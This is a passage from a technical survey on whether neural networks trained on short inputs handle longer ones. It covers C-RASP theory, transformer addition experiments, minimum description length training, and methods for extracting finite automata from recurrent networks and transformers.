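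For each n, their learner sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 symbols. From all the transformers with room for n positions that reproduce these outputs, it chooses one with almost the smallest penalty. The penalty increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the strength of attention that depends on the distance between positions. The theorem is that if a C-RASP program computes the target, then for every n above some threshold N₀, every transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols.

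The proof resembles Gold's. For every n, the C-RASP program can be turned into a transformer whose penalty stays below a fixed limit, so the learner never needs a transformer with a larger penalty. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below that limit, although infinitely many transformers can implement them. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and by length N₀ the learner has ruled them all out.

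The theorem gives no value for N₀, and Yang and colleagues have since proved that no general computable bound exists for programs with two or more layers. A researcher who trains on inputs of up to 50 symbols therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether 50 is enough. Even when n exceeds N₀, the learner chooses a separate transformer for each n, and each is guaranteed only up to length n, so the theorem does not produce one network that is correct at every length.

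The learner is also very different from ordinary training, which uses a sample of the inputs, follows gradients, does not include this penalty, and may stop at a solution far from the simplest. However, Huang and colleagues show that standard initial weights tend to keep the distance-dependent attention small in wide networks, so ordinary training may have a partly similar bias.

To test whether the theory predicts how real transformers behave, they trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. They counted a sequence as correct only if every output was right. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 languages that finite automata can recognise. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 languages and failed on the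 other four, and the algorithmic problems followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that C-RASP distinguishes the tasks on which transformers can generalise from those on which they can't. It is weaker evidence about any one network. The longest inputs were only three times the training length, and the researchers chose the settings for each task by accuracy on lengths 51 to 100. For most tasks, they then averaged the results of five runs that had reached 100% accuracy on the training lengths. In their preliminary experiments, architectures with perfect accuracy on the training lengths could still perform differently from each other on longer inputs.

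The theory counts against the claim that a transformer trained on parity handles inputs of any length. Huang and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program computes parity. On tasks that no C-RASP program computes, the learner in their theory will fail if the test inputs are sufficiently longer than the training inputs, however long the training inputs are.

Letting a transformer write out intermediate steps only partly changes this, according to Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. They give a C-RASP program for parity that writes "even" and "odd" in turn until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. But the transformers they trained from scratch to solve parity in steps did not generalise to longer inputs. Results improved when they added signpost tokens, which label positions much as in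 the earlier parity experiment. They also prove that, with a fixed alphabet, the guarantee covers only problems that a certain class of shallow circuits can solve, which probably excludes tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements.

### Ten runs with the same data

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found that networks trained on the same data from different initial weights gave different answers at some lengths. This would not happen if training always returned the simplest function that fits the data. The team trained transformers with 25 million weights to add decimal numbers of up to 40 digits. They wrote the lowest digit first and labelled every digit with its place, which made the task easier and favoured generalisation, because a short RASP-L program exists for addition in this format.

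The best of ten runs was more than 98% accurate on 100-digit numbers, a record for this kind of model. The runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All ten were perfect on numbers of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. A second experiment combined three sets of initial weights with five orders of the training data. Changing only the order often changed accuracy on long numbers substantially, although some initial weights gave similar results with every order. Accuracy on long numbers also fluctuated during training.

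Standard ways of encouraging simplicity did not solve the problem. Moderate weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, made good generalisation slightly more likely, but most of the variation remained. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had no clear benefit at a low rate and did serious harm at a higher one. Longer training inputs helped much more. Models trained on up to 10 digits did not generalise beyond 10, but those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits reached 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively. This is roughly what one would expect if longer examples rule out more wrong solutions.

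The good networks seem to have learned something close to addition, with most errors coming from occasional slips rather than a different algorithm. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had only one wrong digit, and the mistakes showed no systematic pattern. An accuracy of 98% at 100 digits corresponds to an error rate of about 0.02% per digit. If that rate stayed the same on longer numbers and the errors were independent, accuracy would fall to 82% at 1,000 digits and 13% at 10,000.

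### Training networks to be simple

Researchers can make simplicity part of the objective instead of relying on training to favour it by itself. The minimum description length (MDL) principle does this by choosing the network that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the network and to describe the training data with the network's help. Good predictions shorten the description of the data. Memorising accidental details lengthens the description of the network, so it lowers the total only if it shortens the description of the data by more.

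Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, store each weight as a fraction and encode its numerator and denominator with the whole-number code mentioned above. A weight of 1 takes 7 bits, while the leaky parity network's 0.999, or 999/1000, takes 43. The two networks give the same answers on all strings of up to 692 symbols, so the correct network would score 36 bits better under an MDL objective that measured fit only by these answers. Under the prior that halves with every bit, this gives the correct network odds of about 69 billion to one.

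Gradient descent cannot minimise this objective, because the number of bits needed to write a weight as a fraction jumps as the weight changes. Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It kept a population of 125,000 small recurrent networks, repeatedly changed their weights and connections at random, and favoured those with shorter total descriptions. The table gives the results for the larger training set on each task. That set had 500 strings for most tasks, 400 pairs of numbers for addition and 20,000 strings for the task with two kinds of brackets.

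| Task | Test accuracy | What the researchers proved for every length |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿb²ⁿ | 100% | next-symbol probabilities correct to within 0.000001 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 100% | probabilities correct to within 0.2, or 0.0001 where they should be 0 or 1 |
| Balanced brackets, one kind | 100% | no closing bracket or end of string where it would be illegal |
| Binary addition | 100% | every digit of the sum is correct |
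| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 99.9% | nothing |
| Balanced brackets, two kinds | 99.3% | nothing |

The proofs were possible because the networks were small enough to trace by hand. The addition network reads one digit from each number at a time, starting with the lowest. One unit adds the two digits and the carry from the previous step, giving a sum from 0 to 3. A second unit halves this sum and rounds down to get the next carry. The output is the sum minus twice the new carry. The first carry is correctly set to 0, and if the carry is correct at one step, the output digit and the next carry are correct too. The network is therefore correct at every length. All these numbers are small and exact, so the proof also holds in fixed precision, unlike the proofs for the counting networks, which need counters that can grow without limit.

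The network for one kind of bracket shows that a network with a short description can still be wrong in rare cases. In the training distribution, the probability of another opening bracket was always 0.3. The probability the network gives falls as more brackets are open, reaching 0.11 when ten are open. Such deep nesting was so rare in the data that correcting the error would have saved few bits. For two kinds of brackets, the researchers built a correct network by hand. Its total description was shorter than that of the network their search had found, so the objective favoured the correct network but the search failed to find it.

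Standard training objectives can favour a network that has not learned the general algorithm. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ with 3,360 combinations of settings and random seeds. They trained on strings up to n = 21 and selected the network with the lowest loss on strings with n from 22 to 71. That network was correct for strings up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few because it gradually lost part of its count.

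They also built an LSTM by hand that counts correctly for every n. Its gates need large weights to open and close fully, so the usual penalties on large weights raise its loss heavily. With the weakest L1 penalty they tried, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, the lowest loss they found was about 250 near the hand-built network and about 17 near the trained one. Under the MDL objective, the hand-built network had the better score, about 3,920 compared with about 5,880 for the trained one. They could examine only small regions around each network, so they cannot exclude a faulty network elsewhere with a better MDL score.

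*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) describes follow-up experiments that began with networks that already solved their tasks perfectly. Training with the standard penalties, or with none, moved the networks away from the perfect solution. With the minimum description length (MDL) objective, the genetic algorithm mostly kept the perfect networks or found smaller ones with nearly the same predictions. But on a small fragment of English, it replaced a perfect network of 870 bits with one of 414 bits that gave some correct next symbol a probability of zero. By the paper's figures, the total description of this faulty network was about 457 bits shorter, so minimising description length does not guarantee a correct network either.

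Shaw and colleagues developed a differentiable description-length objective for transformers. A solution they built by hand for an algorithmic task scored well on this objective and generalised well. But standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find such solutions.

### What this is worth for one network

These results can help someone decide how much a passed length test should count for a single network. If the task has a C-RASP program and most runs of the same training method handle longer inputs, a network that has passed every test up to length N will probably work somewhat beyond N. This estimate is more reliable if the other runs used the same architecture, data format and training lengths, since changing any of these can change the result. If the network is a transformer and no C-RASP program exists for the task, passing the test is weaker evidence, and the network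 may well fail on longer inputs.

This kind of evidence cannot show that a network handles inputs of any length, because a network that learns something close to the general algorithm can still fail. The trained LSTMs had learned to count, with small leaks, and the best addition networks made only occasional errors. Such networks can work at two or three times the training length and still fail on longer inputs. The favourable odds calculated above apply to alternatives that need extra code or a more complicated fraction. Ordinary training does not penalize extra digits in a weight, so it has no comparable bias towards 1 over 0.999.

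Researchers cannot estimate the missing probability from past training runs either, because they can use length tests to count how many of 20 networks add 50-digit numbers correctly, but not how many would add numbers of every length correctly. In the experiments above, researchers established correctness at every length only by examining the weights of networks that they had built by hand or could trace unit by unit.

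## Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Most recurrent networks have a state of tens or hundreds of numbers, too many to trace by hand as Lan and colleagues did for their adding network. Since about 1990, researchers have instead tried to recover a simpler machine, usually a finite automaton, that describes what the trained network computes. They call this extraction.

Extraction splits the claim that a network is correct on inputs of every length into two parts. The first is that the automaton computes the target, which a short calculation can settle for all lengths. The second is that the network agrees with the automaton on every string. This part still covers infinitely many strings, and most extraction methods check it only on a sample.

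### Comparing the automaton with the target

An algorithm can compare two automata by starting both in their start states, feeding them the same symbols, and listing the pairs of states they can be in at the same time. If the automata have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the search soon ends. If it finds a pair in which one automaton accepts and the other rejects, the symbols that led there form a distinguishing string. Otherwise, the automata are equivalent.

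Suppose that a researcher extracts this automaton from a network trained on parity:

| Current state | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Answer if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|
| no 1s (start) | no 1s | one 1 | reject |
| one 1 | one 1 | more | accept |
| more | more | more | reject |

It accepts the strings that contain exactly one 1. When it runs alongside the two-state parity machine, the search finds four pairs of states. The string 111 leads to the last pair, which combines "odd", an accepting state, with "more", a rejecting state. A test of all strings of up to two symbols would have missed this disagreement, because a string that short has an odd number of 1s only if it has exactly one.

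Researchers usually minimise the extracted automaton first, by merging all states that give the same answers on every continuation of the input. Every automaton has a single smallest equivalent, apart from the names of its states, so an automaton with hundreds of states may reduce to the two-state parity machine.

### Dividing the state space into a grid

An early method divides the network's possible states into cells. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used networks whose state consists of N numbers between 0 and 1. They split the range of each number into q equal intervals, which gives q^N cells, and treated each cell as a possible state of the automaton. The extraction then works as follows:

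1. The cell that contains the network's initial vector becomes the start state.
2. From that vector, the researcher runs the network for one step on each symbol and records which cell the new vector falls in.
3. If the cell is new, it becomes a new state, which accepts if the network's output is above 0.5. The vector that reached it first represents the whole cell from then on.
4. If the cell already has a state, the researcher records the transition but doesn't follow the new vector any further.
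5. The search ends when every state has a transition for every symbol. The researcher then minimises the result.

In Omlin and Giles's worked example, the network has two state numbers and the grid has nine cells, but the search visits only six before it ends. Step 4 allows the search to end this early, but it relies on the assumption that all vectors in a cell will behave alike on all future inputs. If they don't, the automaton describes only the first vector to reach the cell.

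The result also depends on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different minimal automata from one network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8. All three classified all 1,000 training strings correctly, but only the automaton for q = 3 was correct on every string. Different minimal automata accept different languages, so at most one of the three could describe the network exactly. Omlin and Giles recommend choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training data. This rule is sensible for their aim of recovering the language, but the network may not behave like the smallest automaton.

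In their main experiment, the target was a randomly generated automaton with ten states. The table gives average error rates for 25 networks trained on 1,000 strings and for the automata extracted from them.

| Test strings | Networks | Smallest automaton that fits the training data | Other automata that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| Random strings of 100 symbols | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
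| Random strings of 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |

The smallest automata were much more accurate than the networks they came from. This makes them useful for identifying the language, but unreliable as descriptions of what the networks do. If the networks are wrong on 4.59% of long strings and the automata on 0.02%, the two must disagree on at least 4.57% of them on average. A researcher who reported the automaton's accuracy as evidence about the network would overstate the network's accuracy.

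Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to an internal version of the automaton that becomes less stable as strings get longer. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they trace this instability partly to the S-shaped function that computes each state number, and give a method of setting the weights that provably avoids it.

### Clustering the states

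A grid becomes impractical for larger networks. Dividing each of 50 state numbers into just two intervals gives 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. Clustering avoids this by grouping only the vectors that the network produces. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran each network on a set of strings and recorded its vector after every symbol. They then used k-means to sort these vectors into a chosen number K of groups around their averages. Each group became a state. For each state and symbol, they counted which groups the network moved to next and kept only the most frequent transition.

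If K is too small, vectors that should be different states end up in one group, and the same symbol then seems to lead from that group to two different states. Keeping only the most frequent transition for each symbol makes the automaton deterministic. But the rare transitions may be the ones in which the network departs from the algorithm, so this step can remove the evidence a tester is looking for.

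Wang and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars, seven small languages over 0 and 1 that researchers often use as a benchmark. The fourth contains all strings without three 0s in a row. After 40 rounds of training, a network for this language was perfect on test strings of up to 15 symbols, but its accuracy on strings of 200 symbols was below 1%. The automaton extracted from the network's behaviour on short strings was correct on all of the long strings, so it did not describe how the network handled them.

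A study should therefore report two separate scores, as *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does. Accuracy is the share of strings on which the automaton's answer matches the target's, and fidelity is the share on which it matches the network's. Only fidelity is evidence that the automaton describes the network, and only for strings like those in the sample.

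### Learning the automaton by asking questions

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an unknown automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher, so it needs no access to the network's internal vectors. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether the target accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton and asks whether that automaton is equivalent to the target. If the two differ, the teacher must return a counterexample, which is a string that one accepts and the other rejects.

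The algorithm arranges the answers in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column for an ending, and each entry records whether the target accepts the two joined together. Beginnings whose rows differ must lead to different states. For parity, the algorithm starts with the empty string as both its only state and its only ending. The string 0 gets the same answer as the empty string, so it leads back to the same state. The string 1 gets a different answer, so it leads to a second state. The row for 10 matches the row for 1, and the row for 11 matches the row for the empty string. After five membership queries, every transition leads to a known state, and the algorithm proposes the two-state parity machine. If the target had more states, the teacher's counterexample would supply new endings, which would split at least one state in two.

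With a perfect teacher, L\* always finishes with the smallest automaton for the target. A researcher can answer membership queries perfectly by running the trained network. The equivalence query is harder to answer because it requires determining whether the network and an automaton agree on strings of every length. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes an exact answer as "likely to be intractable" and uses an approximation.

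Their teacher builds a second automaton from the network's vectors, much as in the grid method, and compares it with the one L\* proposed. It starts with all vectors in one region and divides regions only when it has to. Suppose two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. For some ending, the proposed automaton accepts one string and rejects the other, while the second automaton treats them alike, so at least one automaton is wrong about one of the extended strings. The teacher runs the network on both extended strings. If the proposed automaton is wrong about either, L\* receives that string as a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and the teacher divides it. The teacher accepts the proposal when the two automata no longer conflict.

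Every counterexample found in this way is real, because it is based on the network's own output. The network also distinguishes between strings that lead to different states of the proposed automaton, so the number of these states is a lower limit on the number the network needs. If the smallest automaton for the target has fewer, the network doesn't compute the target. Agreement on all strings up to length m + n − 2 would guarantee equivalence, but calculating that length requires an upper limit on the network's number of states, which L\* doesn't provide. Weiss and colleagues also point out that the teacher's acceptance does not guarantee that the network and the automaton are equivalent.

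### Errors that random sampling missed

The method proved very good at finding faults. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU on 44,697 strings of letters and brackets, until it correctly classified every one as balanced or unbalanced. During extraction, L\* proposed automata that handled one more level of nesting after each counterexample, up to a depth of eight. Then, after a search of about 11 seconds, the teacher returned an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

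For comparison, they ran L\* with a teacher that looked for counterexamples by random sampling. It tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, starting with the shortest. In 400 seconds it found only two counterexamples, both of which the network classified correctly. The resulting automaton handled brackets nested at most two deep.

They found errors of the same kind in LSTMs and GRUs trained on three other languages, although each network had 100% accuracy on its training set and on a test set of 2,000 strings.

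| Language | Training strings | A string the network wrongly accepted | States in the automaton when time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 |
| Letters with the digits 1 to 5 in order | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 |
| Simple lists in square brackets | 20,000 | [S, | 441 |

The teacher found the counterexample "25.net", which is not an email address because it has no @ sign, in less than two seconds. Random sampling found no new counterexample for this network in 400 seconds. There are about three billion six-character strings over the 38-character alphabet, so a random sample covers almost none of them.

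In the digits example, a researcher could easily have stopped too early. After 9.5 seconds, L\* had proposed the correct automaton for the language. The teacher searched for another 85 seconds before it found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains none of the digits from 2 to 5. The correct automaton needs only seven states, including one for strings that have already broken the rule. Once L\* had shown that the network distinguished more than seven, it was clear without a longer test that the network had learned a different language.

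All three strings in the table are shorter than many of the training strings. The errors on them fall within the tested lengths, so a larger length bound would not have revealed them.

The older methods did worse on the same kinds of network. On networks trained on random languages, a grid with two intervals per number often produced automata that had more than 60,000 states and were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. For the email network, k-means with up to 100 clusters returned an automaton that rejected every string. L\* did much better when the network had learned a simple language. It recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita grammars in under two seconds each, and for 36 of 54 networks trained on random languages. In one further case, the teacher accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, so false acceptance can happen in practice.

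### Later methods

Later researchers gave the sampled equivalence query a statistical guarantee. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes an adaptation of L\* that is proven to converge in probability under a relaxed notion of equivalence. It also describes work on weighted automata, which suit networks that predict the next symbol because they assign each string a number instead of a yes or no.

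Such a guarantee, like the 3/n rule for length tests, applies only to strings drawn from a particular distribution. The leaky parity network, whose single state value shrinks by 0.1% at every step, would almost certainly give the same answers as the parity machine on a million random strings of 2,000 symbols each.

Other work changes the inputs or the purpose of extraction. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) learn automata over very large or infinite alphabets, which is useful when a network's inputs are measurements instead of symbols. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes a method that changes the network's design and training to make its states easier to cluster, then extracts a transducer, an automaton that produces an output string. Because the transducer is the product, it no longer matters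 whether the original network would have worked on long inputs.

### States that merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe used extraction to explain how a network of 100 ReLU units, trained on strings of up to 10 symbols, could learn parity for strings of any length. At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton from the vectors that the training strings produced, treating vectors as the same state if they were closer together than a small tolerance.

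At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each training string, which amounts to memorising the answers. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led back to an existing state. The loss fell at the same moment on strings of all the longer lengths that van Rossem and Saxe tracked. The sudden jump in accuracy they found when they varied the data and the initial weights also coincided with a sharp change in the number of states.

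They explain the merging by continuity. Suppose two strings should get the same answer whatever symbols follow, and the network is right about the first but not yet about the second. Nearby vectors produce similar outputs, so moving the second string's vector towards the first's improves its answer. Gradient descent therefore tends to pull the two vectors together. Their model predicts that vectors merge only if there is enough data and the initial weights are small, and only for strings that never need different answers. In the experiment, all 103,460 pairs that merged met this last condition.

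This is better evidence than the length test alone, because it identifies a mechanism that doesn't depend on length. Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar results with networks trained on randomly generated automata of up to seven states. In a small transformer trained on subtraction, they found that the attention patterns merged, but they found no clear merging of the internal vectors.

They also argue that, once the learned automaton is finite, it must be equivalent to the task's automaton if the training data contain all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the task's automaton. Their reason is that these strings reach all the states of the task's automaton, and the two automata agree on them.

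For parity, the condition would require only the seven strings of up to two symbols. The three-state automaton that accepts strings with exactly one 1 gives the right answer on all seven, and these strings reach all three of its states, but it is wrong on 111. The argument fails because a longer string can lead to the same state as a training string but have a different correct answer. In this automaton, 11 and 111 both lead to the state "more".

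A correct condition must include the size of the learned automaton. By the m + n − 2 bound, agreement on all strings of up to 10 symbols guarantees parity only if the learned automaton has at most 10 states after minimisation. It may well have more, since nothing in the training data limits its size. Van Rossem and Saxe report that their final automaton had far more than two states before they minimised it, and explain why they expect such redundant states.

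Their result for this automaton doesn't depend on the faulty condition. They minimised it and obtained the two-state parity machine, which proves that the extracted automaton computes parity for inputs of any length. This doesn't prove that the network follows the automaton, because they merged vectors that were close but not necessarily identical. They set the tolerance at one hundredth of the standard deviation of the network's vectors.

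### A correct automaton from the leaky network

The leaky parity network shows that merging states within even a small tolerance can hide a failure on longer inputs. Suppose we run the network on all 1,023 strings of up to nine symbols and treat values of its state number h that differ by less than 0.01 as one state. After a string with an even number of 1s, h lies between 0 and 0.009. After a string with an odd number, it lies between 0.990 and 0.999. These ranges still hold after one more symbol, so every transition leads to one of the two groups. The extracted automaton is exactly the two-state parity machine, although the network fails at length 693.

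The first merger already introduces an error. After the string 1, h is 0.999, and after 10 it is 0.998001. Extraction merges these values into one state, but the same continuation can produce different outputs from them. If 691 zeros follow, the first value falls to 0.5004 and the network outputs "odd", while the second falls to 0.4999 and the network outputs "even". The automaton misses this difference because a 0 always leads from its odd state back to that state, while in the network the losses in h accumulate from step to step.

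Using Van Rossem and Saxe's relative tolerance would not help. The standard deviation of h on short strings is about 0.5, so the tolerance would be about 0.005, and extraction from strings of up to four symbols would produce the same two-state machine.

Slightly longer strings don't reveal the fault either. After a 1 followed by 11 zeros, h is 0.988, more than 0.01 below its first odd value, so a strict comparison would record a new state. But the new state also outputs "odd", and another 0 changes h so little that the network seems to stay in that state. Minimisation would then remove the new state as redundant. The minimised automaton looks the same whether the redundant state is a harmless copy, as van Rossem and Saxe expect, or a sign that the network's state is drifting.

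The grid method has the same difficulty, even with a fine grid. If the range of h is divided into 1,000 intervals, the search reads a 1 and then zeros, passing down through 45 cells. In the last of these, another 0 lowers h from 0.95598 to 0.95502, which is still in the same cell, so the search records a loop. The search ends after visiting 89 cells, and minimisation again produces the two-state parity machine. With more than 2,000 intervals, each further 0 would move h into a new cell until it passed 0.5, and the automaton would show the error. But a tester who didn't already suspect a leak of this size would have no reason to choose such a fine grid. For a state of 50 numbers, dividing the range of each into 2,000 intervals would give more than 10¹⁶⁵ cells.

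The teacher that Weiss and colleagues designed would also accept the parity machine. L\* proposes it after five membership queries. The teacher begins with a single region, finds that it contains both 0 and 0.999, and divides it halfway between them. It then checks where each symbol leads from the two regions, finds no conflict, and accepts. By then it has run no string longer than two symbols on the network, except perhaps the two labelled examples the user provides at the start.

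A tolerance of zero would remove the gap, since vectors that are identical in every bit produce the same outputs on any further input. But the search might then have to record an enormous number of vectors before every transition led back to one of them. For van Rossem and Saxe's network, it would be useful to know whether the merged vectors become identical after a few more symbols or slowly drift apart.

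### Kolen's objection

Researchers knew early on that nearby vectors might not represent the same state. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that extraction could produce illusory automata. By definition, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input, but a grid or clustering algorithm groups vectors by their position at a single moment.

Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that receives no input and outputs A or B, depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within 0.01 of each other. By the seventh step, some produced A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region in which the network operates. The network is chaotic, which means tiny differences in its state grow exponentially. Vectors from the same cell will eventually separate, however small the cell, and the extracted machine will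 seem to choose its next state at random even though the network is deterministic.

The leaky network is not chaotic. If it reads the same symbols from two different starting states, the distance between the states shrinks by a tenth of a percent at every step. Extraction still fails because both states drift towards the threshold and one crosses it first. Kolen's point about the definition of a state covers this case, and his remedy of studying the network as a dynamical system need not involve chaos.

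He also argued that the complexity of the extracted machine may come from the observer. For example, a point moves around a circle at a steady speed while an observer records at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Over many possible speeds, the records form a language of runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length, which no finite automaton can recognise. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records form a language of a still more complex type, even though the point moves in the same way.

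This argument is a good reason not to say that a network "is" a certain kind of machine merely because someone has divided its states in a particular way. It has less force against a claim about length generalisation, because such a claim specifies the inputs and how to read the network's answers. The observer can't choose either, so whether an automaton gives the same answers is a definite question.

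One reply to Kolen was to make the network's states discrete. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) trained with a smooth function but replaced it with a step function when the network classified strings. Each number in the state vector could then take only a few values, so nearby vectors became identical and there was no tolerance to choose. Das and Mozer built clustering into the network itself, assuming that its true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights have added noise. Omlin and Giles noted that both methods reportedly improved performance on new strings, but that such networks might be harder to train. These methods replace the continuous network, so they don't show that an existing one behaves like an automaton.

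Another reply relies on a theorem that Mike Casey published in 1996. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* summarises the theorem as showing that if a recurrent network robustly models a regular language (one that some finite automaton recognises), it must organise its states to correspond to that automaton. This explains why extraction so often works on well-trained networks. But a tester can't use the theorem to establish that a network handles inputs of any length, because it assumes that the network already models the language robustly.

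Wang and colleagues replied with experiments. For each Tomita grammar, they trained ten networks from different random initial states and extracted 13 automata from each, with K between 3 and 15. The share of correct automata averaged 75% and ranged from 50% to 100% depending on the grammar. When K was large enough, the initial state made little difference, and they concluded that extraction is very insensitive to it.

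That is evidence that the method reliably recovers the language, but it doesn't address Kolen's concern, which was that small differences can grow while a single network runs. Wang and colleagues instead varied the state from which each network started its training. They also counted an extraction as successful if the automaton matched the language, not the network, so extraction succeeded even on the network whose accuracy at length 200 was below 1%.

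Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants only the automaton and discards the network. Someone who keeps the network has to show that its vectors can never leave the regions that the automaton's states represent. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, proves this for small adding networks by showing that every input maps each region into the interior of that region or another one. A later section explains how such proofs work.

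## Extracting a program from a transformer

Extraction from a recurrent network relies on the fact that two strings leading to exactly the same state vector get the same answers on every continuation. A transformer has no such vector but stores vectors for every earlier position, so its memory grows in proportion to the input (*Key-Value Means*, 2026). *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a transformer as a recurrent network whose state can grow without limit.

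Suppose an attention head weights all positions equally and so computes the share of 1s. The strings 01 and 0101 both have a share of one half and end in the same symbol, so a one-layer transformer without position information produces the same final vector for both. If the next symbol is a 1, the share becomes 2/3 for the first string and 3/5 for the second. Identical vectors can therefore be followed by different ones, so merging them would be a mistake even with a tolerance of zero.

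In this one-layer case, the proportions of the symbols summarise the information about the past that is available to attention. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) notes that this is no longer true with several layers, because the vectors stored at a position then also depend on the context in which its symbol appeared. At fixed precision, every transformer has an equivalent finite automaton, but that automaton can be far too large to write down.

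### Applying L\* to transformers

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the L\* method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. L\* itself needs only the network's answers, but the teacher that looks for counterexamples also needs internal vectors to divide into regions, so they gave it the vector from which the transformer computes its output. They argue that a transformer that recognises a regular language must distinguish the automaton's states somewhere, even if it works out the state from the whole string each time instead of updating it. Another team had trained a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and applied L\* to the imitation, but Adriaensen and Maene point out that the resulting automaton describes the imitation rather than the transformer.

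They extracted Moore machines, automata that label each state instead of only accepting or rejecting. They trained one-layer transformers on seven languages with strings of 32 symbols, tested them on strings of 100, and repeated each experiment three times.

The transformers trained on parity were correct for only about the first 17 symbols on average. Over the last ten positions of the test strings they were right 46% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The method still returned the correct two-state parity machine in two of the three runs. The leaky parity network was designed to have this problem, but these were ordinary trained networks, and they failed well within their training length. Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the correct automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The parity runs show that it can also find the correct automaton when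 the transformer has not learned the language, so a correct extracted automaton is not evidence of learning.

The method was more useful for diagnosing networks that had learned the wrong language. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings that belong to the target language. For the language of strings made up only of 1s, these networks got every answer wrong over the last ten positions of the test strings. The extracted machines agreed with the networks on every test string. These machines lacked the state that an automaton enters once a string has broken the rule, and the training data contained no such strings.

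Sequence accuracy, a common measure, can miss this fault. It counts a string as accepted only if the network labels every symbol in it as allowed, so nothing after the first forbidden symbol affects the result. A network that lacks the state can therefore score 100%.

### A weighted automaton with a cut-off length

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to construct the missing state. The output of an attention head at position n is a fraction. Its denominator is the sum of exp(qₙ · kⱼ) over all positions j up to n, where qₙ is the query vector at position n and kⱼ is the key vector at position j. Its numerator is the same sum with each term multiplied by a value vector vⱼ. A recurrent network can compute the output from running totals, which take up a fixed amount of space.

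These totals are valid for only one query. The next symbol usually produces a different one, and the network would then have to start again from the beginning of the string. In a one-layer transformer without position information, keeping separate totals for each symbol of the alphabet could solve this, since each symbol always produces the same query. With more layers, the number of possible queries has no limit.

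The second step approximates the recurrent network with a weighted automaton. To compute its output for a string, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path the string can take through its states, then adds up the products. Agarwal and colleagues choose a cut-off length θ and build a table with a row and a column for every string of up to θ symbols. Each entry is the network's output on the row's string followed by the column's string. They then approximate this table with one of low rank r, in which every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, and use the new table to calculate the weights of an automaton with r states.

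For every string of up to θ symbols, the automaton's output differs from the network's by at most C × η, where η is the error in approximating the table and C is polynomial in θ, r and the size of the alphabet. The theorem gives no such bound for any longer string. For all lengths together, it bounds the total error relative to a probability distribution. If strings longer than θ have a total probability of at most δ, they add at most 2δ to this error, even if the automaton is wrong on all of them. The proof also requires the automaton to give these strings little total weight, but the theorem does not list this as a condition.

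The table grows exponentially with θ. With two symbols and θ = 20, it has about 4.4 trillion entries, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, it has more than 6 × 10¹⁸. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that computational difficulties have kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

### Rewriting the weights as a program

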